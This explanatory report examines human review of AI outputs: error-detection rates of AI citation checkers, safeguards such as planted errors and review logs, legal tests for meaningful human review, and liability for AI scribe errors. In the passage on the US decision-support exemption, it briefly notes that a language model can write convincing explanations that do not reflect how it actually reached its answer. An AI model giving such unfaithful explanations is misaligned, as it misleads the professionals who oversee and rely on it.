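| Gemini 2.5 Flash with searching | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 with search missed 15.6% of the errors, and about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flags in practice, because half of the brief excerpts contained errors and real filings are likely to contain fewer.

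Detection also depends on the kind of error. GPT-5 found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. *Is this Citation on Point?* reports that 14 language models caught at least 93% of errors in which researchers had swapped the cited case for another. Models appear to have done far worse in Demir's experiment, where they often chose a similar but wrong holding, probably because a subtle misreading is harder to spot than a swapped case.

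### Citations behind paywalls

Court opinions are in the public domain in the United States, but many are hard to get for free. LePhantomCite's checkers relied mainly on CourtListener, a free database with incomplete coverage. About a fifth of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. CourtListener also doesn't show whether a later ruling has overturned a case, so a checker could approve a citation that is accurate but no longer good law. Commercial databases fill these gaps but charge up to $100 per query.

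AI checkers can also flag a real case as invented when it is missing from a database. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. Gemini flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5, which searched more widely, flagged 25%. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can quickly confirm that such a case exists, but someone without a lawyer may delete a correct citation.

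Lack of access to commercial databases can't fully explain GPT-5's poor results on page numbers, though Liu, Stammbach and Henderson blame it, rather than the model's ability, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* Their blog post reports that GPT-5 caught only 18.2% of wrong page numbers, compared with 52.8% in the paper, so something other than access to those databases evidently helped. GPT-5 had run out of steps in 36.7% of the missed errors that the paper analyzed, which did not include page numbers. In another 30.6%, it had failed in more basic ways, such as stopping before checking every citation.

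LePhantomCite tests software without a lawyer, so the 15.6% miss rate is for the software alone. If a lawyer independently missed 40% of errors, the two together would miss about 6% (15.6% × 40%). But a lawyer who checks only the flagged citations would miss at least 15.6%, and lawyers may be tempted to skip the other citations when the software reports no problems.

The software would still catch some human mistakes. It found more than ten citation errors in the original briefs, including a volume number typed as 216 instead of 276. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps to check an excerpt, which typically had two citations. The longest brief in the researchers' collection had over 1,000 citations. The lawyer would spend most of the checking time on false alarms. If each false alarm took three minutes to clear, those among 100 GPT-5 flags would take about three hours.

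### Enforced delays

An enforced delay, such as the Swedish scribe's mandatory review period, is meant to get people to read by giving them time, but they can just as easily answer an email until the timer runs out. The Swedish data show no measured effect on missed errors.

Buçinca's 30-second wait is weak support for a delay after the draft appears, because participants waited before seeing the AI's suggestion. They had the problem in front of them and little to do but think about it. People who already have a draft don't have the same reason to form their own view.

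Delays also take the same time whether or not the draft needs checking. Thirty seconds on each of 20 notes a day adds up to ten minutes, much of it spent on drafts with nothing wrong. Delaying only doubtful drafts, such as those with a red light, would take less time.

### Planted test errors

An employer could measure the share of errors reviewers miss by planting a few known errors in ordinary drafts. There is reason to think this would also reduce misses, but little direct evidence, because the experiments with planted errors didn't test whether people became more careful afterwards. The closest evidence is research in which people who had encountered a system's errors during training later checked its output more.

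Part of the reason for planting errors is that people miss errors more often when errors are rare. If 0.5% of a scribe's drafts are wrong and the clinic plants errors in another 1%, physicians will encounter errors three times as often. But a physician who knows that the clinic will remove the planted errors has no extra reason to look for them unless missing one has consequences or at least leads to a conversation.

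Planted errors take up little of a reviewer's time, but measuring one person's miss rate with them is slow. If one draft in 100 were altered, a physician who signs 20 notes a day would see one planted error a week and need about 20 weeks to see 20. If that physician missed eight of the 20, their true miss rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Combined results for a whole clinic would be much more precise. The software must remove every planted error before the note takes effect, because any left in would endanger the patients the test is meant to protect.

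### Monitoring how much people edit

The case for tracking edit rates as a safeguard rests on reasoning alone, and that reasoning is fairly weak. Edit rates are easy to collect and take none of the reviewer's time, and a manager might reasonably look into a physician who approves 300-word notes within five seconds. But a low edit rate may only mean that the drafts are good, and staff who know their manager is watching the rate can raise it by swapping synonyms.

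*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. This is more useful than counting edits because, if the clinic later learns the right answer, it can count how often clinicians changed a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result, and how often they did the opposite. It also takes more of clinicians' time, because they have to decide before they see the AI's result.

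### Drafting only where the system is reliable

A system can also withhold a draft when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose that 800 of a clinic's 1,000 visits are simple and the scribe makes errors in 1% of those notes, while the other 200 are complex and it makes errors in 20%. Reviewers miss 60% of the errors. About 29 of the scribe's errors would remain in the final notes if it drafted every visit, compared with about five if it drafted only the simple ones.

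If writing each of the 200 complex notes by hand took five minutes longer, the clinic would spend 1,000 extra minutes to avoid 24 errors, or about 42 minutes per error. That is worthwhile if a missed error wastes 200 minutes, as in the earlier example, though physicians would also make some mistakes in the handwritten notes.

It is hard to know beforehand which drafts will be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a test in which 20 people used the same AI system to scan the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, so a single accuracy figure would have been a poor guide to any one scan. The review recommends that such systems check the quality of the scan and give no answer when the input is unsuitable.

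Withholding unreliable drafts reduces the number of errors that reach reviewers, but it doesn't make reviewers better at catching the rest. The remaining errors will be rarer, and so perhaps easier to miss.

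## When does the law treat a human review as real?

A person's approval does not always make an AI output a human decision in law. UK data protection law treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. California requires clinics to tell patients that AI wrote a message unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. Other rules depend on what the software lets a reviewer do, so they can apply in the same way whether or not the reviewer is careful.

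Suppose a clinic's software reads patients' messages, recommends who should get an appointment this week and drafts the replies. A nurse approves 100 of these outputs in ten minutes without changing any. The legal effect of those approvals depends on where the clinic is and what the software does.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

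If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Using health data in such a decision requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Most visit notes probably fall outside Article 22 because a record of a consultation is not a decision, but a refusal of treatment or a final grade could fall within it.

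According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), UK and EU guidance already advised that reviewers should check a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. This advice addresses an apparent loophole in the word "solely", since employers could otherwise just have someone click "approve".

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked for the data it held on her, SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as trade secrets and said that its customers made the lending decisions.

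The Court held that the score could itself be a decision if lenders drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank generally could not have explained it because it didn't have the information.

An organisation therefore can't assume that Article 22 is irrelevant just because a person makes the final decision. But the SCHUFA ruling may not extend to a clinic that runs its own software. The Court was worried about a gap in protection where three parties are involved, whereas a patient can ask the clinic about both the AI's recommendation and the nurse's approval. A court might treat the recommendation as the decision, as in SCHUFA, or ask whether the nurse's review was genuine.

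The ruling also gives no percentage for "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. Heavy reliance doesn't prove carelessness, since even a thorough reviewer will approve nearly everything from an accurate system.

Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), argues in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that the amendment could let companies justify automation merely because their business model depends on it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital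 rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament can't begin until Parliament has agreed its own position, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This part of the Act has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics, such as their health or performance at work.

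A lack of meaningful review has more serious consequences for decisions that use health data than for those that use most other kinds. A university that lets software award grades without meaningful review must tell students about the decision and let them respond, contest it and have a person intervene. A clinic generally can't use health data to make a significant decision without meaningful review unless the patient has explicitly consented. Without that consent, there must be a substantial public interest, and the decision must be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

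The Act does not define "meaningful", but it uses a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The nurse clearly had that opportunity. Since Parliament chose different words for everyone else, meaningful involvement presumably requires more than an opportunity to intervene.

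The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, gives more detail in draft guidance. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- have the authority and discretion to change it
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

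Reviewers should be meaningfully involved in every decision, and employers should keep a record of how. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The review must also come before the decision takes effect, so a clinic can't make up for a missing review by reviewing the decision after a patient complains.

This guidance isn't final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. Ministers can also make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement, which could replace much of the ICO's interpretation.

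Employers may be overestimating how much their staff contribute to decisions made with automated tools. In recruitment, the ICO found that many employers described their tools as supporting human decisions, though there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

LOTI's 2026 report on automated decisions in the UK, *Humans in the lead*, points out that many decisions outside Article 22 still require human review under wider data protection law or public sector rules.

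### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design systems for "high-risk" uses so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

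In education, the high-risk uses are:

- deciding who gets a place at a school or university
- evaluating what students have learned
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

AI grading normally counts as high-risk. A tool that only improves the wording of a teacher's finished comment may fall under the exception for systems that don't materially influence a decision, unless it profiles students.

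The Act treats health AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. It also lists systems that triage emergency patients, help public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare, or assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Many AI scribes will probably fall outside these categories. Tandem's scribe, for example, is a class I medical device in the EU, and most class I devices need no outside assessment.

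None of the Article 14 duties apply yet. An amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including those in education, and until 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other products covered by Annex I. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives both dates. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, the duties were postponed because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready on time.

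Even when Article 14 applies, the nurse's approvals alone would not breach it. The provider must make it possible to override outputs, but overseers don't have to override a given share of them or spend a minimum time on each. Article 14 requires actual verification for biometric identification, but not for grades or diagnoses. Except in some policing and border uses, two competent people must separately verify a biometric match before anyone acts on it.

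The Act gives employers a more limited role. Under Article 26, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clinic that expects a nurse to clear 100 outputs in ten minutes arguably fails to provide that support. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe responsibility for automation bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and employers. This is a weakness because the employer usually sets the workload and the provider can do little about it.

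It is also unclear how regulators will test for effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist might confirm that the screen has an override button and a warning about automation bias. In an experiment, testers could plant errors and count how many the overseers catch. Many systems would probably pass the checklist but fail the experiment, since even physicians trained in AI did much worse when the AI's advice contained errors.

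### California's notice to patients

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a person. Messages only about administrative matters, such as scheduling or billing, are exempt.

The clinic can omit both the notice and the instructions if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed the message. The provider doesn't have to edit it, so a nurse who reads a draft carefully and sends it unchanged meets the condition, but an unlicensed receptionist who does the same doesn't.

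AB 3030 doesn't define "reviewed" or require a record of the review. The word presumably means more than "read", since the statute uses both. A nurse who checked only the tone of a reply, much as the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* checked only flow and grammar, would have read it but arguably not reviewed it.

A clinic can avoid this uncertainty by putting the notice and instructions on every AI-drafted message. How quickly the nurse approves the drafts would then not matter under AB 3030, but patients would be no safer from a wrong reply.

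### When decision-support software escapes device rules

In the United States, software intended for diagnosing or treating patients is generally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Congress exempted some software that supports professionals' decisions in 2016. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
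- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a healthcare professional.
- It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they aren't meant to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), replaced a 2022 version. To meet the fourth condition, the software or its labelling should explain in plain language what information the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and what its limitations are. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation.

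The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gives only one recommendation as a device. Under the new guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This spares physicians a list of implausible alternatives, but it may give them less reason to stop and think.

The fourth condition requires only that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation. If the clinic's software shows its sources clearly, one nurse ignoring them doesn't make it a device. The maker's marketing could matter more than the nurse's behavior. An advertisement promising that nurses can clear 100 recommendations in ten minutes would suggest that the company expects them to rely primarily on the software.

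Language models make this condition harder to apply. If a recommendation links to the blood result behind it, the nurse can check that result. But a model can also write a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, and a professional who reads that explanation may not have reviewed the real basis for the answer.

### One hundred approvals in ten minutes

The table shows how each rule would apply to the nurse's approvals if the clinic were in that rule's jurisdiction. The comparison is based on the assumptions that the recommendations significantly affect patients' access to care and that the software is high-risk under the AI Act.

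| Rule | Likely effect of the approvals | Most useful evidence | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decisions may be solely automated | How often staff reject recommendations, especially refusals | How much reliance is too much, and whether SCHUFA covers a clinic's own software |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Probably no meaningful involvement | Time on each output, pages opened, the nurse's training and authority | The meaning of "meaningful", which ministers can change |
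| AI Act, Article 14 | No breach from the approvals alone | The system's design and tests with planted errors | How effective oversight must be |
| California's AB 3030 | The clinic probably needs to include the notice and instructions | Reading time and the nurse's licence | What counts as "reviewed" |
| US decision-support exemption | Little or none | What the software shows, its labelling and its marketing | How well a language model must explain itself |

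Review time is the clearest evidence against the nurse. The typical draft reply at Groningen had 50 words. At 240 words a minute, reading 100 such drafts would take about 21 minutes, not counting the patients' messages. The nurse can't have read them all unless she had read them earlier.

But she may well have done so. Some people read a whole batch first and then approve it all at once, and a log that records only approvals would show an hour of careful work as ten minutes of approvals. To distinguish careful review from quick approval, the clinic would need to record when she opened each message and draft.

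The lack of edits is weaker evidence. If 5% of the outputs are wrong and a careful nurse catches 60% of the errors, she would correct about 3% of outputs. She would then have about a 5% chance of correcting nothing in 100 outputs (0.97¹⁰⁰). But if only 0.5% are wrong, the chance is about 74% (0.997¹⁰⁰). An investigator therefore has to know how accurate the system is before drawing strong conclusions from an empty edit log.

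The overall approval rate can also hide how often the nurse accepts refusals, where patients have the most to lose. Suppose the software recommends an appointment for 90 patients and a refusal for another ten, and the nurse overturns five of the refusals and nothing else. She has approved 95% of the recommendations but only half of the refusals. The second figure matters more under SCHUFA, because the Court's reasoning concerned how often a low score led to a refusal.

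Missing records would mainly hurt the clinic, because the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it processes personal data lawfully. The nurse's name beside each decision may not be enough. Detailed logs could expose a poor review, but they could also help the clinic notice six-second approvals and give the nurse more time before a regulator or a patient's lawyer asked about them. Whether an injured patient could claim compensation is a separate question.

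## Who is liable when a professional adopts a wrong AI output?

A patient harmed by an error in an AI-drafted note usually has the strongest claim against the physician who signed it and the hospital that employs that physician. In the United States, a claim against the company that made the AI is much harder to win. EU law makes such claims easier for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, because it now expressly covers software and doesn't let the company pay less when a physician missed the error.

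Courts have decided very few cases of this kind, so most of the analysis applies general rules to hypothetical ones. Suppose a rheumatologist tells a patient to take fifteen milligrams of methotrexate, an arthritis drug, once a week. The hospital's AI scribe writes 50 mg in the draft note, and the rheumatologist signs it unchanged six seconds after opening it. A month later, a colleague renews the prescription from the note. The patient takes the higher dose and develops severe bone marrow damage.

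| Claim against | What the patient must prove | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Physician (negligence) | She owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused the harm | Whether a competent physician would have caught the error |
| Hospital (vicarious liability) | The physician was negligent while doing her job as its employee | Whether she was an employee |
| Hospital (its own negligence) | It chose, introduced or monitored the scribe carelessly, which caused the harm | How much testing a hospital owes its patients |
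| Developer (US product liability) | The scribe was a defective product, and the defect caused the harm | Whether software is a product, and whether the physician's signature excuses the developer |
| Developer (EU product liability) | The same, with easier rules of evidence | Whether a draft meant for review is defective if it contains an error |

### The physician

In an American negligence claim, the patient has to show that each element is more likely true than not. The rheumatologist clearly owed a duty of care and the patient clearly suffered harm, so the dispute would be about breach and causation.

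Whether a physician has breached their duty depends on the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent physician in the same specialty would do with the resources available. AI scribes haven't changed who is responsible for the clinical note. *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, an article in the Washington law journal WJLTA, notes that Medicare rules require the person responsible for a patient's care to review and sign entries in the record.

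The rheumatologist's lawyer might argue that competent physicians often miss such errors. In Biro's simulation, at least 13 of 20 physicians missed each planted error. But those physicians were judging replies to patients they had never met, whereas the rheumatologist had said "fifteen" herself and only needed to read the number. An expert witness would probably tell the jury that a competent rheumatologist reads a methotrexate dose before signing.

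An omission might be easier to excuse because it is harder to notice. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, gives the example of an AI scribe that leaves out a drug the patient already takes, so a later prescription interacts with it. The patient's lawyer would still ask why the physician didn't compare the note with the medication list.

The colleague who renewed the prescription could also have noticed that 50 mg a week was unusual, and may share the blame. This would hardly excuse the rheumatologist, since physicians write notes partly so that others can rely on them. But if the colleague had taken the dose from somewhere else, the claim over the note would fail because the note would not have caused the harm. WJLTA describes the necessary chain of events as narrow, and many wrong notes will harm nobody because a pharmacist queries the dose or the patient remembers what the physician said.

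### The hospital

If the rheumatologist is an employee, the hospital is liable for her negligence at work even if it did nothing wrong. Many physicians in American hospitals are independent contractors, though. If she is one, the patient would have to show that the hospital presented her as its own physician and, in most states, that the patient relied on this.

The hospital can also be liable for its own carelessness. Medical Economics (2025) lists validating AI tools, training staff and auditing use among a health system's duties. A patient might argue that the hospital never tested the scribe on drug doses, or that it knew physicians were signing notes within seconds and did nothing.

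The extent of this duty is uncertain. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about defective jaw implants, a New Mexico appeals court refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for a product the treating physician chose. The court left open whether the hospital had a duty to investigate the implants, partly because it saw little value in a hospital repeating the FDA's work.

That objection is weaker for AI scribes. According to *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence* (Gerke et al., 2025), the FDA doesn't regulate current AI transcription tools as medical devices, so a hospital that tested one would not be duplicating the FDA's work. Few hospitals could examine the language model itself, but any hospital could have someone read a list of drug doses aloud and check what the scribe writes down.

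### The developer under US law

The patient could claim that the developer was negligent, for example because it never tested whether the scribe confuses "fifteen" with "fifty". Under strict product liability, the patient has to show a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. The design might be defective because the scribe doesn't highlight unusual doses, and the warnings might be inadequate if the developer knew the scribe confused the two numbers and didn't tell users.

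Most American courts have hesitated to apply product liability to healthcare software. They have tended to treat it as a service that offers recommendations, while the physician makes the decision. This argument seems particularly strong for an AI scribe, because the physician was in the room and knows what she said, whereas she may have no independent way to check an image classifier's prediction.

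In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, the court held that the developer owed no duty of care for interpreting scans or making diagnoses, because the software licence gave the clinic final responsibility for both (Black, *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*). The ruling concerned negligence, so it doesn't settle whether the same licence would defeat a strict liability claim.

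In *Lowe v. Cerner*, by contrast, the court found a viable claim that a defective interface in drug-management software had misled physicians, according to the American Council on Science and Health. The claim was viable even though those physicians stood between the software and the patient. The patient in the methotrexate case could argue that the scribe also misled the professional using it when it turned fifteen into 50. The developer would answer that the wrong number was plainly visible in the draft.

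FDA regulation could affect such a claim if the scribe were a medical device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many injury claims under state law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a device that went through a less demanding process. A developer whose scribe is not a medical device cannot use this defense.

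### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the Legislature's analysis of the bill, gives the example of an AI that misdiagnoses a patient. It also says that nobody had tested the autonomy defence in court, so the law is largely a precaution.

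The bill as enacted lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and the patient still has to prove every element of the claim. The text doesn't support the objection from TechNet, a technology industry group, that the bill would impose strict liability and exclude arguments about foreseeability and user error.

AB 316 would therefore make little difference in the methotrexate case. The developer couldn't argue that the scribe acted independently, but it could still blame the physician for not reading the note. If a jury put 80% of the fault on her side and 20% on the developer's, the developer's own share of a $1 million award would be $200,000.

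### The developer under EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, expressly counts software as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. As in American strict liability, the patient doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

Under Article 13, the developer's liability to the patient isn't reduced when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the harm. In the methotrexate case the physician is a third party, so the patient could recover the full amount from the developer. The developer could then try to recover part of it from the physician or the hospital under national law. The old 1985 directive had a similar rule but didn't mention software.

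The developer would probably focus on whether the scribe was defective. Courts must consider a product's instructions, and if these require physicians to check every draft, the developer can argue that people are entitled to expect safety only after review. But courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use. Given the research on automation bias, a developer would struggle to argue that it could not foresee some physicians signing drafts unread. A patient could argue that a safe scribe would highlight an unusual dose of a dangerous drug, even if the instructions require review.

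The developer might also argue that the note is only information. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that media content and e-books are not products under the Directive. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice, applying the old directive, held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The developer could compare the scribe's note to that column, but the comparison seems weak because the patient is complaining about software that failed at its one task of recording what the physician said.

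The Directive also makes it easier for patients to prove their case. If the patient presents a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer doesn't. The court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm. A recording that says "fifteen" and a draft that says 50 might be enough to show such a malfunction. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only need to show that a defect is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

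A hospital that builds its own scribe counts as the manufacturer, since the Directive includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

### When the new EU rules apply

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but a May 2026 correction changed it. A scribe a hospital installed in 2025 normally stays under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new ones. Scribe developers can replace the underlying language model, so the parties may well argue over whether a particular update changed the risk enough to bring the scribe under the new rules.

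Countries must also pass their own laws implementing the Directive by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and 12 other countries had draft laws. It found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

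Delays in passing the national law matter because a patient generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until that law takes effect, courts can only interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as the existing law's wording allows.

Each country's own law still governs negligence claims against the physician or hospital. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new attempt. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over whether to bring such rules back.

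The UK is considering a similar change to its product liability law. In October 2026, its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products, and it expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

### What the edit log could prove

Both sides could use the edit log in the methotrexate case. The patient's lawyer would point out that the physician signed the 300-word note six seconds after opening it, which is too little time to read it. The physician might answer that she had checked the dose on another screen. If the log also showed that she had corrected doses in a dozen earlier notes, that would suggest that she usually checks, but it would also show that she knew the scribe got doses wrong.

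A monthly report showing that physicians signed a third of their notes within ten seconds would count against the hospital as evidence that managers knew about the problem, particularly if nobody acted on it. Evidence of spot checks and follow-up conversations would help the hospital's defence.

The developer may hold the most revealing records. Suppose its logs show that physicians at other hospitals had changed 50 to 15 in methotrexate notes 400 times. The patient could argue that these corrections gave the developer ample warning of a defect, while the developer could argue that they show review works when physicians do it. The patient's lawyer would then ask how often the error had gone uncorrected, which no one could determine from the logs without comparing the notes with recordings.

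The recording may matter more than the log, because it would show whether the physician said "fifteen". If the hospital or developer has deleted it, the case may depend on two people's memories of what the physician said. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* notes that there are no established standards for audit trails showing how a clinical note was produced, so which records survive may depend largely on a product's settings.

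Patients in Germany may find it easier to get these records, because the country's new act lets courts order third parties, as well as the defendant, to disclose evidence. A patient who sues the developer could therefore ask for the hospital's logs. But third parties can withhold trade secrets, and if a third party refuses to disclose evidence, the court doesn't presume a defect.

### If the physician overrides a correct suggestion

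Now suppose the scribe recorded 15 mg correctly and the physician changed it to 50 by mistake. The developer would have an excellent defence, because its draft was right. The log would preserve the correct dose next to her edit, and the claim against her would be stronger than in the original case.

The answer is less obvious when the AI gives advice. Suppose the scribe also suggests lowering the dose to 10 mg because a blood test shows weak kidneys. The physician rejects the suggestion and keeps the patient on 15 mg, which causes the same damage. The patient's lawyer would argue that the physician ignored a warning.

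The first legal issue, however, is what a competent rheumatologist would have done with that blood test. If most would have lowered the dose, the physician was probably negligent regardless of what the AI suggested. If 15 mg was accepted practice, she would probably not be liable, even though the AI turned out to be right. American malpractice law generally protects physicians who follow accepted practice, which in many states includes the practice of a respectable minority.

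Under the same rule, a physician who follows AI advice outside accepted practice and harms the patient is likely to be liable, at least until following such a system becomes part of the standard of care. Fear of liability encourages physicians to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. However, experiments with mock jurors suggest that ordinary people may be more forgiving of a physician who follows the AI.

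### If the physician had no time to check

In the second variation, the scribe writes 50 mg as before, but the hospital has scheduled the physician so tightly that she has 30 seconds for each note. Reading a 300-word note at 240 words a minute takes 75 seconds, and comparing it with the recording would take far longer.

The claim against the hospital becomes much stronger, because it introduced a tool that depends on review and then left no time for it. The physician can point out that the standard of care takes available resources into account. But she still signed a statement about a dangerous drug, and finding one dose in a note may take only a few seconds. A court could well find both her and the hospital negligent. Her position would be better if she had told the hospital in writing that the schedule was unsafe.

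A physician with experience as an independent medical examiner in Texas argues in KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026) that real review requires the records, enough time to compare them and the authority to decide. Physicians who sign without these, the physician argues, still carry a reviewer's liability. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) similarly warn in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that clinicians may bear liability for errors they have limited control over.

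These objections are stronger as criticisms of how hospitals organise work than as legal defences. If the physician is an employee, the hospital or its insurer will often pay the compensation anyway. She may still face a disciplinary complaint and a malpractice record, which she cannot pass to her employer.

In the EU, a tight schedule could also support a claim against the developer. If the company advertised that physicians could finish a note in 30 seconds, it would struggle to argue that signing without a full check was an unforeseeable use of the product.

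### How contracts and insurance move the cost

A court decides who owes the patient money, but contracts can change who pays. Suppose a court awards $1 million and assigns 70% to the hospital and 30% to the developer. If the licence requires the hospital to reimburse the developer for claims over notes that physicians didn't properly review, the hospital could pay the full $1 million. If the developer has instead promised to cover the hospital's losses from transcription errors up to $100,000, the hospital pays $600,000 and the developer $400,000.

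The terms hospitals agree with AI vendors are mostly secret. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* describes vendors' indemnity clauses (promises to cover another party's losses) as confidential and specific to each organisation, so it gives no detailed advice on them. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, recommend that healthcare organisations negotiate their AI licences carefully. A large hospital system can probably do so, but a physician in solo practice may have to accept the standard terms.

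The *HeartWise* decision shows that a licence can also limit the claims of a patient who never agreed to it. In the EU, Article 15 of the Directive prevents this for product liability. The developer and the hospital can still divide the cost between themselves, but their contract can't reduce what the developer owes the patient.

A few developers accept more of the risk. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance for the system and assumes liability for injuries it causes. The system is designed to reach a diagnosis without a specialist reading the images, so there is no reviewer to blame. Companies that make AI scribes have much less reason to accept liability as long as physicians sign every note.

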